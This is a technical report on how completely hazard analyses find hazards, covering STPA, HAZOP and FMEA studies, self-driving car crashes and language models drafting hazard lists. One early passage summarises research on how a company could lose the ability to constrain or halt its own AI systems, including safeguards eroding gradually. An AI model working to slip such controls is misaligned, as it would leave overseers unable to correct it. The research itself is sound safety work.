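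### STPA for general-purpose models

People can use general-purpose models for a very wide range of tasks, so these models have no short list of functions like "brake for pedestrians". Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observes that the leading developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. He argues that without such a method, nobody can be very confident that a safety case hasn't missed a significant risk.

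He chose STPA because much of the danger lies in how a model interacts with the people, software and procedures around it. Analysts can map those interactions even if they can't interpret the model's inner workings. He also notes that the method takes modest effort. In a pilot study at Google, which concerned the reliability of its services rather than AI, two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects. Doing this work at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

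Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario and concluded that it can identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss. This is a weaker finding than a measured difference between two teams. He took the hazards from an existing threat model, so the German team's warning about STPA's starting point also applies here. He recommends using STPA to complement developers' existing tests and capability thresholds, or to check their coverage.

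In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study how a company could lose the ability to reliably constrain or halt what its own AI systems do, and they explain why they did not use the older methods. Fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. HAZOP assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent, and FMEA catalogues the failures of individual components. Numerical risk models don't work either, because there is no agreed way to divide the problem into steps and no past catastrophe to estimate rates from.

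They combined STPA with two related methods, one that examines early descriptions of a system for gaps in responsibility and one that examines how everyday work varies. They found three general kinds of omission. Published frameworks can leave outsiders unable to verify who is responsible for a decision or what information they receive. A sound intervention can come too late to work. Safeguards can also weaken gradually through ordinary variation in how people work, with no single failure to mark the change. Tests of a model on its own would probably not reveal any of these.

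Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, so a responsibility with no named owner in them may well have one in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which have the advantage of recording each judgement so that others can challenge it. Two teams could therefore each fill in every cell of their tables and still disagree about the hazards.

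## How much do hazard analyses miss in practice?

Researchers can measure what an analysis missed only by comparing it with a second source of hazards, such as another team, another method or later accidents. Few have done so. The most informative experiments took place in Finnish industry in the 1980s and in a British defence project about twenty years later. None involved a learned component, so their figures don't apply directly to a system like the pedestrian detector. But they tested methods that teams still use, mainly HAZOP and FMEA, and a team analysing a learned component can make the same mistakes.

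### Reliability, coverage and validity

By the 1980s, critics were complaining that safety analyses overlooked causes of accidents, but hardly anyone had measured how many. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a Finnish doctoral dissertation of 1985, did this for HAZOP and for another method called work safety analysis. Suokas used three measures:

- *Reliability* is the number of hazards that one analyst or team finds, divided by the number that everyone in the experiment finds. To obtain it, Suokas had people analyse the same object separately.
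- *Coverage* is the share that a method finds of the hazards it is designed to look for. The findings of other methods provide the list to compare with.
- *Validity* is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method also finds.

Suppose three teams analyse the braking car, two with HAZOP and one with STPA, and together they list 25 causes of a late or missing brake command. One HAZOP team lists 15 of them, so its reliability is 15/25, or 0.6. HAZOP is designed to find 20 of the 25, and the two HAZOP teams together list 18 of those 20, so the method's coverage is 0.9. Over the next two years, 10 causes appear in crash reports, and 7 of them are on the HAZOP lists, so HAZOP's validity is 0.7.

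If all three teams forgot about wheelchairs, reliability and coverage would not change, because both depend only on what somebody in the experiment found. The omission would lower validity, but only after the car had hit someone in a wheelchair.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports Suokas's figures for HAZOP as 89 per cent for coverage and 71 per cent for validity. Reliability for hazards reached 100 per cent in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50 per cent when Suokas also counted the events that could lead to an accident and the permanent pitfalls of a workplace. In one case the analysts missed over 40 per cent of a subsystem's hazards, and in another the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

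Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the search procedures, which work more like rules of thumb than algorithms. Different people given the same guide word, such as "late", may think of different problems. *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (Suokas, 1988) later proposed the three measures as a general way to judge such analyses. Caseley and colleagues found no further published evidence that industry had used them.

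### Incidents at Finnish process plants

Suokas and Pyy (1988) ran a larger test of validity in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 incidents from a data bank. The four methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks for mistakes operators could make) and the management oversight and risk tree (which looks for weaknesses in how an organisation controls its risks). For each factor that contributed to an incident, they decided whether the methods would have identified it in an analysis of the whole plant.

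Overall validity was 0.55, so the methods would have missed nearly half of the contributing factors. Validity was 0.66 for physical causes, 0.49 for human causes and 0.33 for causes in management and information flow. The evaluators expected the methods to cover this last group mostly in general terms, without identifying what went wrong in the particular incident.

For the braking car, a physical cause could be a cracked camera housing. A human cause could be a mechanic who replaces the windscreen and leaves the camera pointing slightly too high. An information cause could be a complaints department that never tells the engineers about near misses. If the Finnish pattern holds for cars, an analysis is about twice as likely to include the cracked housing as the unreported near misses.

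These figures rest on judgement, since nobody ran the four methods on the plants. An evaluator who already knows that a valve was left open can easily believe that a HAZOP team would have thought of it, which would make the methods look better than they are. Using a collection of incidents biases the figures in the other direction, because hazards that engineers foresee and control well rarely cause incidents and so are underrepresented. It isn't clear which bias is larger. The ranking of physical, human and management causes is probably more trustworthy than the 0.55, because both biases affect all three groups.

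According to the evaluators, the hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process's state. Such misdiagnosis is similar to a car's detector failing to register a person, although Suokas and Pyy studied chemical plants with human operators. They recommended adding detailed analyses of important human tasks and systematically collecting experience from operating plants to supplement what analysts predict at the design stage.

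### Two contractors and one requirement

The UK Ministry of Defence sometimes pays two companies to develop competing designs from the same user requirement. Caseley and colleagues used one of these competitions, for an unnamed piece of land vehicle equipment, to find out how far two competent teams would agree about hazards. Both contractors followed the same safety standard and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on the main tasks related to hazard identification, and the ministry's assessor judged their principal safety engineers to be of a similar standard.

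An independent safety auditor compared the two lists of hazards halfway through the project. A different auditor compared them again at the end, without seeing the earlier result. Some entries were easy to match because both contractors had described the unintended activation of the same function. Others required judgement. For example, one contractor listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other listed "high audible noise level", which could also refer to noise that reveals a unit's position to an enemy. One contractor had a single entry for "human error", while the other had separate entries for stressful working conditions, poor training and poor manuals.

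Only one of the two contractors listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. Both hazards look obvious in hindsight, but Caseley and colleagues take these omissions as a sign of how hard it is to identify even simple hazards.

The study used *capture-recapture*, a method from biology, to estimate how many hazards both contractors had missed. A biologist catches some animals, tags them, releases them and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about half of the population. With hazards, one contractor's list serves as the tagged animals and the other's as the second batch.

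Let N be the unknown total number of hazards, N₁ and N₂ the numbers that the two teams find, and N₁₂ the number that both find. Assume that all hazards are equally easy to find, and that the second team's chance of finding one doesn't depend on whether the first team found it. The second team should then find about the same share of the first team's hazards as of all hazards:

N₁₂ / N₁ ≈ N₂ / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

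N ≈ N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

At the end of the project the contractors had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 41 / 35, or 46.9. Between them they had found 40 + 41 − 35 = 46, so the formula implies that they had jointly missed about one. The midpoint figures were much worse:

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
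| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Contractor 1's estimated share of the total | 67% | 85% |
| Contractor 2's estimated share of the total | 49% | 88% |

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the analyses had matured. This is plausible, but the change of auditor could also explain some of the improvement, because a more generous auditor would match more entries. A few decisions about wording can change the result considerably. If the second auditor had accepted only 30 pairs instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7, with 51 hazards found and almost four missed by both analyses.

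The midpoint column leaves out hazards for some optional enhancements that the customer later abandoned. With these included, the contractors had 46 and 40 hazards, but still only 22 in common. One contractor had added one hazard for the enhancements and the other had added seven, with no overlap. These numbers are very small, and one contractor may have spent less time on the enhancements. But I would expect poor overlap for a new function, where teams have fewer past accidents and checklists to draw on.

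At the end, each contractor's list still lacked five or six hazards that were on the other's. Some of these gaps were legitimate because the two designs differed. But although both contractors had exceeded the ministry's minimum for safety work, comparing the lists gave the ministry potential omissions to point out to the winner. That made the comparison useful whether or not the estimated total was accurate. Caseley and colleagues conclude from this project and earlier work that finding 85 or 86 per cent of hazards early on may be a reasonable expectation, but one competition between two teams is weak evidence for that figure.

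### Why the estimate can flatter the teams

Capture-recapture underestimates the number of hazards if some are easier to find than others. Suppose both teams find the same 40 of 60 hazards. The estimate is 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, which implies that they found every hazard, although they missed a third.

Real teams don't overlap this perfectly, but the problem remains when they overlap less. Suppose 40 of the 60 hazards are easy, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The other 20 are hard, and the chance is only 10 per cent. The teams work independently. On average, each team finds 36 easy hazards and 2 hard ones, for a total of 38. Both teams find 32.4 of the same easy hazards and 0.2 of the same hard ones, for a total of 32.6. The estimated number of hazards is therefore 38² / 32.6, or about 44.3. Together the teams have found 43.4, so the estimate leaves about one hazard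 missed, when they actually missed between 16 and 17.

These invented teams' results are close to those of the real contractors, who identified 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. So we can't tell from the contractors' figures whether they missed one hazard or a dozen.

Two teams analysing the braking car would probably both include rain, low sun and dark clothing, which appear in the standard lists of difficulties for cameras. Both might omit wheelchair users, and their agreement on the other hazards would then raise confidence in an incomplete list. A second team that includes a wheelchair user, or works from accident reports, might find fewer hazards overall but more of those that are hard to find.

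The estimate can also be too high. If an auditor doesn't recognise that two descriptions refer to the same hazard, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows. The same happens when two designs have different hazards, or when teams deliberately divide the work. A large estimate of missing hazards is a good reason to look again, but a small estimate is weak evidence that few are missing.

### Agreement about severity

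The defence experiment also tested correctness. Caseley and colleagues compared how severely the two contractors rated the consequences of the 35 hazards both had found. The ratings agreed for 23 hazards (66 per cent), differed by one grade for seven, and differed by two grades for three. For the remaining two, one contractor expected negligible consequences and the other catastrophic ones.

Most of the disagreements had a reasonable explanation. For example, one design used more toxic materials than the other, so both contractors could have been right about their own equipment. Where the designs didn't differ in a relevant way, at least one of the ratings was wrong, and hazards that are rated too low tend to get too little care.

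Engineers agreed more often in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from industrial hazard analyses of cars. Two functional-safety engineers independently reviewed each entry, including the hazard's severity, how often people would be exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. They agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. But they had first practised together on shared definitions, and they were reviewing existing entries that had already passed quality checks. Agreement is easier when engineers review an existing rating than when each rates the hazard from scratch, and two engineers can agree on a rating that is wrong.

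### What is known about systems with learned components

There is very little evidence on how much hazard analyses miss in systems with learned components. An ideal study would have several teams independently analyse the same system, then compare their lists of hazards with each other and with what went wrong in use. None of the studies below did this, and none reports what proportion of hazards the analysis missed.

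The most detailed recent example is *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). Breast X-rays require strenuous positions that some people with limited upper-body strength can't hold, and staff can't support them during the exposure because of the radiation. The paper's prototype uses two robotic arms to hold the patient and software to estimate the patient's posture from thermal images.

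The team wrote 19 requirements and then applied two methods, SHARD and STPA, to the planned procedure. SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer-based systems, has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. The team used STPA only for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients. For example, a radiographer might accept a posture before the patient has settled, or a patient might move away before the arms have released them.

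After the analyses, the team tightened all 19 requirements and added eight new ones. One original requirement was that the robot respond to a radiographer's command in under a second, even if moving was unsafe. The revised version lets the robot carry out the command only if the patient is ready, the posture is valid and the system has finished starting up. The analyses clearly found gaps in the specification, but the study's method gives no way to count the gaps they missed.

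Stefanakos and colleagues write that combining SHARD and STPA revealed hazards that either method would probably have missed alone. They trace three of the eight new requirements to SHARD alone, three to STPA alone and two to both. The overlap is low because the team had, in effect, told STPA's analysts not to repeat the technical faults that SHARD had already covered. The counts therefore can't show what either method would have missed if the team had used it for everything. For the same reason, they don't support a capture-recapture estimate of the total, which would be 12.5 requirements given five from each method and two in common.

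The tables also give little detail about the perception software. For "wrong posture detected", they list misclassification, obstructed views and poor lighting as causes. A developer can't tell from this list which patients the software would misjudge, and that matters a lot because the robot is intended for people with unusual postures.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) compared FMEA and STPA on text-to-image models. One researcher led both analyses at each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and use by artists. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. For the data preparation stage, FMEA gave 22 failure modes and STPA gave 22 unsafe control actions. Both revealed that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, including those used mainly by particular social groups, a problem the researchers had not seen discussed. Only STPA revealed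 problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late.

This fits the claim that STPA is better at finding coordination problems. However, the same researcher led both analyses, so ideas could have carried over between them. The study had no independent list of hazards to score either method against, and it presents its results as a proof of concept.

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) applied four methods to automatic emergency braking, which is very close to this report's running example. It used a theory of why people accept new technology to evaluate how suitable the methods were for automated vehicles, but did not measure how many hazards each one missed. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), two groups of four engineers analysed emergency braking, but only one group had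 help from AI, so any difference between them can't be attributed to ordinary variation between teams.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes an experiment that has yet to be done, in which several analysts would apply the method separately and someone would compare the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios they identified. The paper leaves this experiment to others. The obvious obstacle is cost, since a repeat analysis pays expensive engineers to produce a document the project already has.

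### What an accident reveals about the analysis

Without such experiments, the best evidence comes from official investigations of incidents. Baybutt (2003) argues in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* that an accident doesn't prove the analysts missed something. The team may have considered the scenario and judged it not credible, or deliberately left that kind of hazard out of the study. Managers may have accepted the risk, engineers may still have been working on a remedy, or a finished remedy may have failed.

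Baybutt worked for a process safety consultancy and was partly defending analysts against lawsuits, but the distinctions are sound. They also matter in practice, because a better search for hazards would not have helped a company that already knew about the hazard and relied on a control that didn't work.

The public record of the three cases below contains little of the companies' own hazard analyses, but it is enough to judge whether people knew of the hazard, whether a requirement was wrong or missing, and whether someone relied on a false assumption. These cases can't show what fraction of hazards analysts miss, because nobody investigates the hazards that analysts found and controlled.

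### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated system was driving the modified Volvo, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

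- At 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
- From 5.2 to 2.7 seconds, the classification switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object.
- At 2.6 seconds it changed to "bicycle", and the system soon predicted that the bicycle would continue along the neighbouring lane.
- At 1.5 seconds it changed back to "other", and the system planned to steer around the object.
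- At 1.2 seconds it was "bicycle" again, now directly in the car's path. Steering around it was no longer possible, and the system held back its brakes for one second.
- At 0.2 seconds the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

The system recorded no sensor or system failures. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, as its designers had intended. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman steadily crossing the road as a new object standing still or travelling along a lane.

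People in one part of Uber knew that pedestrians might jaywalk, but the specification for the automated system had no requirement to deal with this hazard. Uber's training prepared operators for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and some operators told investigators that they had occasionally met them. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. However, the automated system could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block only if it had continuously tracked and classified them as a pedestrian.

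Some of the requirements that did exist were also wrong. Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The invented braking team forgot this hazard when it wrote its specification. Uber addressed it, but the pause made the more serious hazard worse.

The system was also designed not to brake hard when doing so could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. On a rough calculation, the car was about 22 m from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact and travelling at 43 mph. Braking immediately at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. The real reduction would have been smaller, because brakes take time to reach full force. Still, a large reduction in impact speed does not count towards a requirement that covers only avoided collisions.

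Both design choices relied on an attentive operator taking over. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. Uber had the tools to monitor its operators but didn't supervise them properly. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

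The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber made several changes, none of which required discovering a new hazard. It changed the software to allow for jaywalkers and to keep an object's history when its classification changes. It also phased out the braking pause, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and left Volvo's system switched on.

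### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. The company said in its recall notice that the collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. In this case, the software had wrongly registered a collision with the side of the taxi.

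A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so requiring it to pull over after a minor collision is usually sensible. That requirement is dangerous when someone is under the car. In STPA terms, giving the command to pull over caused the hazard. The design also relied on the assumption that the software could distinguish between kinds of collision well enough to choose what to do next.

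It is less clear whether the analysts missed the hazard. They may never have considered that a person could be trapped under the car, or they may have considered it and trusted the software to recognise it. Either way, the requirement to pull over needed an exception that didn't depend on the software classifying the impact correctly.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly failed to stop. By late January 2026, schools had recorded 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Waymo said that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that its cars safely pass thousands of school buses a week.

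Waymo clearly knew about the hazard by then, and in at least one incident a car followed a procedure for it. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the NTSB's preliminary findings.

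The false assumption here was that the remote worker would answer correctly. In STPA's terms, the worker is another controller who can also give an unsafe command, but an analyst could easily have treated the worker only as a safeguard. When Graubohm and colleagues analysed a driverless car, they set aside the two unsafe control actions that involved remote operators. This was a reasonable way to limit a research project, but the same exclusion could leave an incident like the one in Austin out of an analysis.

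The causes of the other incidents are less clear. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met the Austin school district in December 2025 to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that engineers suspected the vehicles had trouble recognising the buses' signals. If they were right, particular light patterns would be a triggering condition, but this hasn't been established.

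It is also unclear whether the remedy worked. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (Republic World, 2026) reports that three days after the update, the Austin school district wrote that five incidents had occurred that month after software changes. The district's lawyer also described a car that passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo maintained that the update had improved its cars' behaviour.

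In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) cites the agency's filing, which said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

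Even though most of the violations came after the update, it may still have made a difference. The period after it may have been longer, Waymo's cars may have met more buses, and schools that knew about the problem may have reported more of the incidents. To judge the improvement, NHTSA would need the number of violations per encounter with a bus before and after the update. Even a much lower rate wouldn't explain why the remaining violations happened. If they had the same cause as the earlier ones, the remedy was too weak. If they had a different cause, such as a wrong answer from a remote worker, Waymo's original account of the problem was incomplete.

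## Do language models make a hazard analysis more complete?

Companies rarely pay for a second, independent hazard analysis, but a large language model can draft one in minutes. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) report generating about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes for one industrial process. The evidence so far shows that such drafts can contain valid hazards that experts missed. We still don't know whether using a model makes an analysis more complete overall, because hardly anyone has measured what the drafts leave out.

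Engineers can ask a language model to brainstorm hazards, fill in a worksheet, look for gaps in a finished human list, or draft a whole STPA for them to review. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. FMEA was the most common subject, with 29 papers, and 38 papers relied mainly on careful prompting. The recurring problems included generic entries, duplicates and missed rare hazards. The last is the most worrying, because human teams tend to miss rare hazards too.

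Worksheets are an obvious job for a language model because they grow quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

### From a description to a list of hazards

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, show what a model-assisted STPA looks like in practice. Their example is an app that recommends hiking trails through a chat window, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

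1. They described the app and asked the model who could be affected, including people who never use it. This gave 20 stakeholders, such as users, developers and local businesses.
2. For each stakeholder, they listed what that person or group values and turned each value into a loss. This gave 145 losses.
3. For each loss, the model suggested states of the system that could lead to it. This gave 1,159 hazards, in a few minutes and for less than 2 US dollars.
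4. The model merged similar hazards, while a person supervised the level of detail. This left 50.
5. They asked for ways to control the hazards, received 10 to 15 ideas for each, and developed controls for three hazards.
6. They drew the new control structure and checked one of its actions, changing the language model behind the app, against STPA's list of ways to go wrong.

The last step revealed that they had added a monitoring dashboard to their design but nothing to ensure that anyone would look at it regularly.

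Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of many of the hazards without this procedure. One example they give is that the app "recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This entry merges two harms that need different controls, trampled plants and a hiker caught in a storm, and a team that fixes one could easily mark the whole entry as resolved. The three hazards they chose to develop concerned personalisation, monitoring and withdrawing consent, so they did not work on the storm hazard. That is reasonable in a position paper meant to illustrate a method, but the paper has no expert analysis to compare with, so readers cannot tell from it what the 50 hazards leave out.

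*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a workflow that puts more emphasis on review. An engineer first writes a short account of the system, and the tool turns it into requirements. After the engineer corrects these, the model generates hazards in a fixed format, guided by categories from safety standards. Engineers then delete duplicates and irrelevant entries. A further step estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it.

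The early checkpoint matters because the hazards depend on the description. An engineer who notices that the braking car's requirements omit wheelchair users can add them before the model generates any hazards.

The institute's Hazard Identification Tool follows this workflow and also adds relevant passages from a store of safety documents to the prompt. In an abstract of the same title, its developers report testing it on a small case of people and machines working together in a factory. The hazards it identified were better than those from an ordinary language model, and it took less expert time than workshops, but its results were less complete than those of experts working without it. Developers have little reason to understate their own tool's performance, so this is fairly credible evidence that it saved time but made the analysis somewhat less complete.

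### What the evaluations counted

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several earlier results. Diemert and Weber (2023) found useful information in 64 per cent of a model's answers to hazard-analysis questions. Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT produced. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* tested ChatGPT on automatic emergency braking and on managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but the study concluded that a carefully designed collaboration could potentially outperform human experts.

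Later tests without human help were not much more encouraging. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in STPA analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four leading models, and Siddique reports that between 19 and 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid.

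Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o more information. They supplied the control diagram as an image, together with the losses and hazards from a worked example in the STPA handbook. Of the 50 unsafe control actions the model generated, 39 were correct and useful, six were correct but useless, and five were wrong. Of the loss scenarios, 98 per cent were useful. The standard was lenient, since an entry counted as wrong only if it didn't fit the system and its surroundings or the model had made something up. The percentages also don't measure completeness, because they cover only what the model wrote. A list of 50 sensible variations on "the brake command comes too late" would score 100 per cent even though it would omit the other three kinds of unsafe control action.

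The clearest count of new findings comes from *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), which studied a system that automatically outlines organs and tumours on scans and plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the system twice, listing 68 failure modes in one study and 290 in the other. A team of physicists, software developers and quality engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the system, then used four language models to look for more. Each person chose a model and prompted it in their own way, and some gave it the user manual.

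The models produced 190 candidates. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes. Only three of these exceeded the high-risk threshold, and all three concerned responsibility among staff. The worst was that users might skip their own checks because they assume the system has already done them. The fourth on the list was that the system might outline organs less accurately for particular ethnic groups, a kind of hazard that comes from training data.

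These results suggest that a model can be useful even after two expert analyses, but three things weaken them:

- The study had no comparison group. Experienced people who spent the same time looking for gaps without a model would probably also have found some.
- Some of the new entries are close to old ones. An earlier analysis had already listed "necessary physics QA not performed", which it blamed on too much trust in automation. Nair and colleagues count the skipped checks as new because the cause is confusion about who is responsible. A stricter judge could have called this a duplicate.
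- The study doesn't report how many of the experts' failure modes the models found. The team removed known failure modes from the list, but the published counts don't show them separately. The models may have missed most of what the experts knew.

The models were also poor at ranking the 79 failure modes by risk. They agreed with the experts on which of two failure modes was riskier only about 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Their average risk priority number was 110, against 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to notice. Scaling the models' numbers down would not have corrected the ranking.

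*SAFARI* tested how well nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, assign the hazard ratings that carmakers use. Under ISO 26262, engineers combine severity, exposure and controllability into an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most care. Hazards below A need no special safety measures. The best model scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. A simple program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

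Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of level A to C hazards that they wrongly rated below A, a serious error, from 14.9 to 41 per cent. The models in the radiotherapy study overrated risks instead, so a project can't correct for such errors with a general rule such as "treat the machine's ratings as cautious".

SAFARI can't show whether models find unlisted hazards. Every case involves the same malfunction, unwanted drive torque, and the prompt includes both the malfunction and the hazard it causes for the vehicle.

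### Why matching an expert list is a poor test

Expert hazard lists have gaps, so a test that measures only how much of an expert list a model reproduces doesn't count any hazards the model finds that the experts missed.

Suppose the braking car has 50 real hazards, and the experts have found 40. Model A generates 45 entries, of which 30 match the experts' list, 5 are real hazards the experts missed, and 10 are wrong. Model B generates exactly the 40 hazards the experts found.

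| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the expert list recovered | 75% | 100% |
| Share of entries that match the expert list | 67% | 100% |
| Share of entries that are real hazards | 78% | 100% |
| Share of all real hazards on the model's list | 70% | 80% |
| Share of all real hazards found by experts and model together | 90% | 80% |

Model B scores best on every measure except the last, which is the one that matters to a team that already has the expert list. Its perfect agreement with the experts also doesn't show that both missed a fifth of the hazards. In a real project, nobody knows the total number of hazards, which is 50 in this example, so only the first two rows are easy to calculate.

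Agreement with experts doesn't establish correctness either. If the experts attribute missed detections to fog when low sun causes them, a model that repeats their mistake scores higher on agreement than one that correctly identifies low sun.

Some reference answers used to grade models are themselves flawed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to link hazards to losses, and found that the handbook they used to grade its answers omitted some valid links. In one of SAFARI's examples of a poor answer, the model describes a straight road, while the experts' text has the car travelling downhill. However, the paper's summary of the scenario mentions an urban road and no slope. The model also omitted the distance to the car in front, which is a fairer criticism.

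A model may also have been trained on the answers to published examples. The STPA handbook has been public since 2018, so GPT-4o's training data may well include it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend private or newly written cases. They would treat the expert list as a baseline for review, record where experts disagree, and measure coverage, correctness and duplicates separately. They add that even these steps would not prove that an analysis is complete.

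Generated hazards can also be compared with past incidents. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws on confidential incident reports from pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. A user chooses an outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and the tool generates contributing factors and a story that connects them. The result gets a realism score based on how closely it resembles a real report that the developers had set aside.

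In one version, a separate search algorithm first selects the factors, giving higher scores to combinations whose parts have occurred before with the same outcome. If past collisions involved low sun and wet roads separately, the two together would be a new but plausible scenario. A factor that appears in no report would add nothing to the score, however dangerous it is. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge this limit and use "novel" to mean a combination that nobody has listed, rather than an unknown way to fail. Finding such combinations is still useful because there are far too many for people to check by hand.

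### The competence shadow

A model's list could also make the people who read it worse at finding hazards. Siddique calls this the *competence shadow* and describes four ways it could happen:

- **Framing.** If the list for the braking car is mostly about sensor faults, engineers will tend to think of more sensor faults and not of unusual pedestrians.
- **Attention.** Checking the entries is a clear task with visible progress. Looking for missing ones is open-ended, so it gets less time.
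- **Confidence.** An engineer who thinks of a hazard that isn't on the list may decide that it can't be important.
- **Time.** Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

Siddique turns this into a formula for the share of hazards that a model and one reviewer find together. Let m be the share that the model finds and h the share that the engineer would find alone. Framing, attention, confidence and time each have a factor between 0 and 1, and s is the product of the four. Then:

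Share found = m + (1 − m) × s × h

The reviewer keeps every valid hazard the model found and adds a reduced share of those it missed. Siddique sets the share the model finds, m, at 0.65 and the share an engineer would find alone, h, at 0.85. Multiplying the factors for framing (0.8), attention (0.3), confidence (0.7) and time (0.6) gives the multiplier s, which is about 0.1. On these values, an engineer with the model's help finds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1 × 0.85, or 0.68, of the hazards, compared with 0.85 alone.

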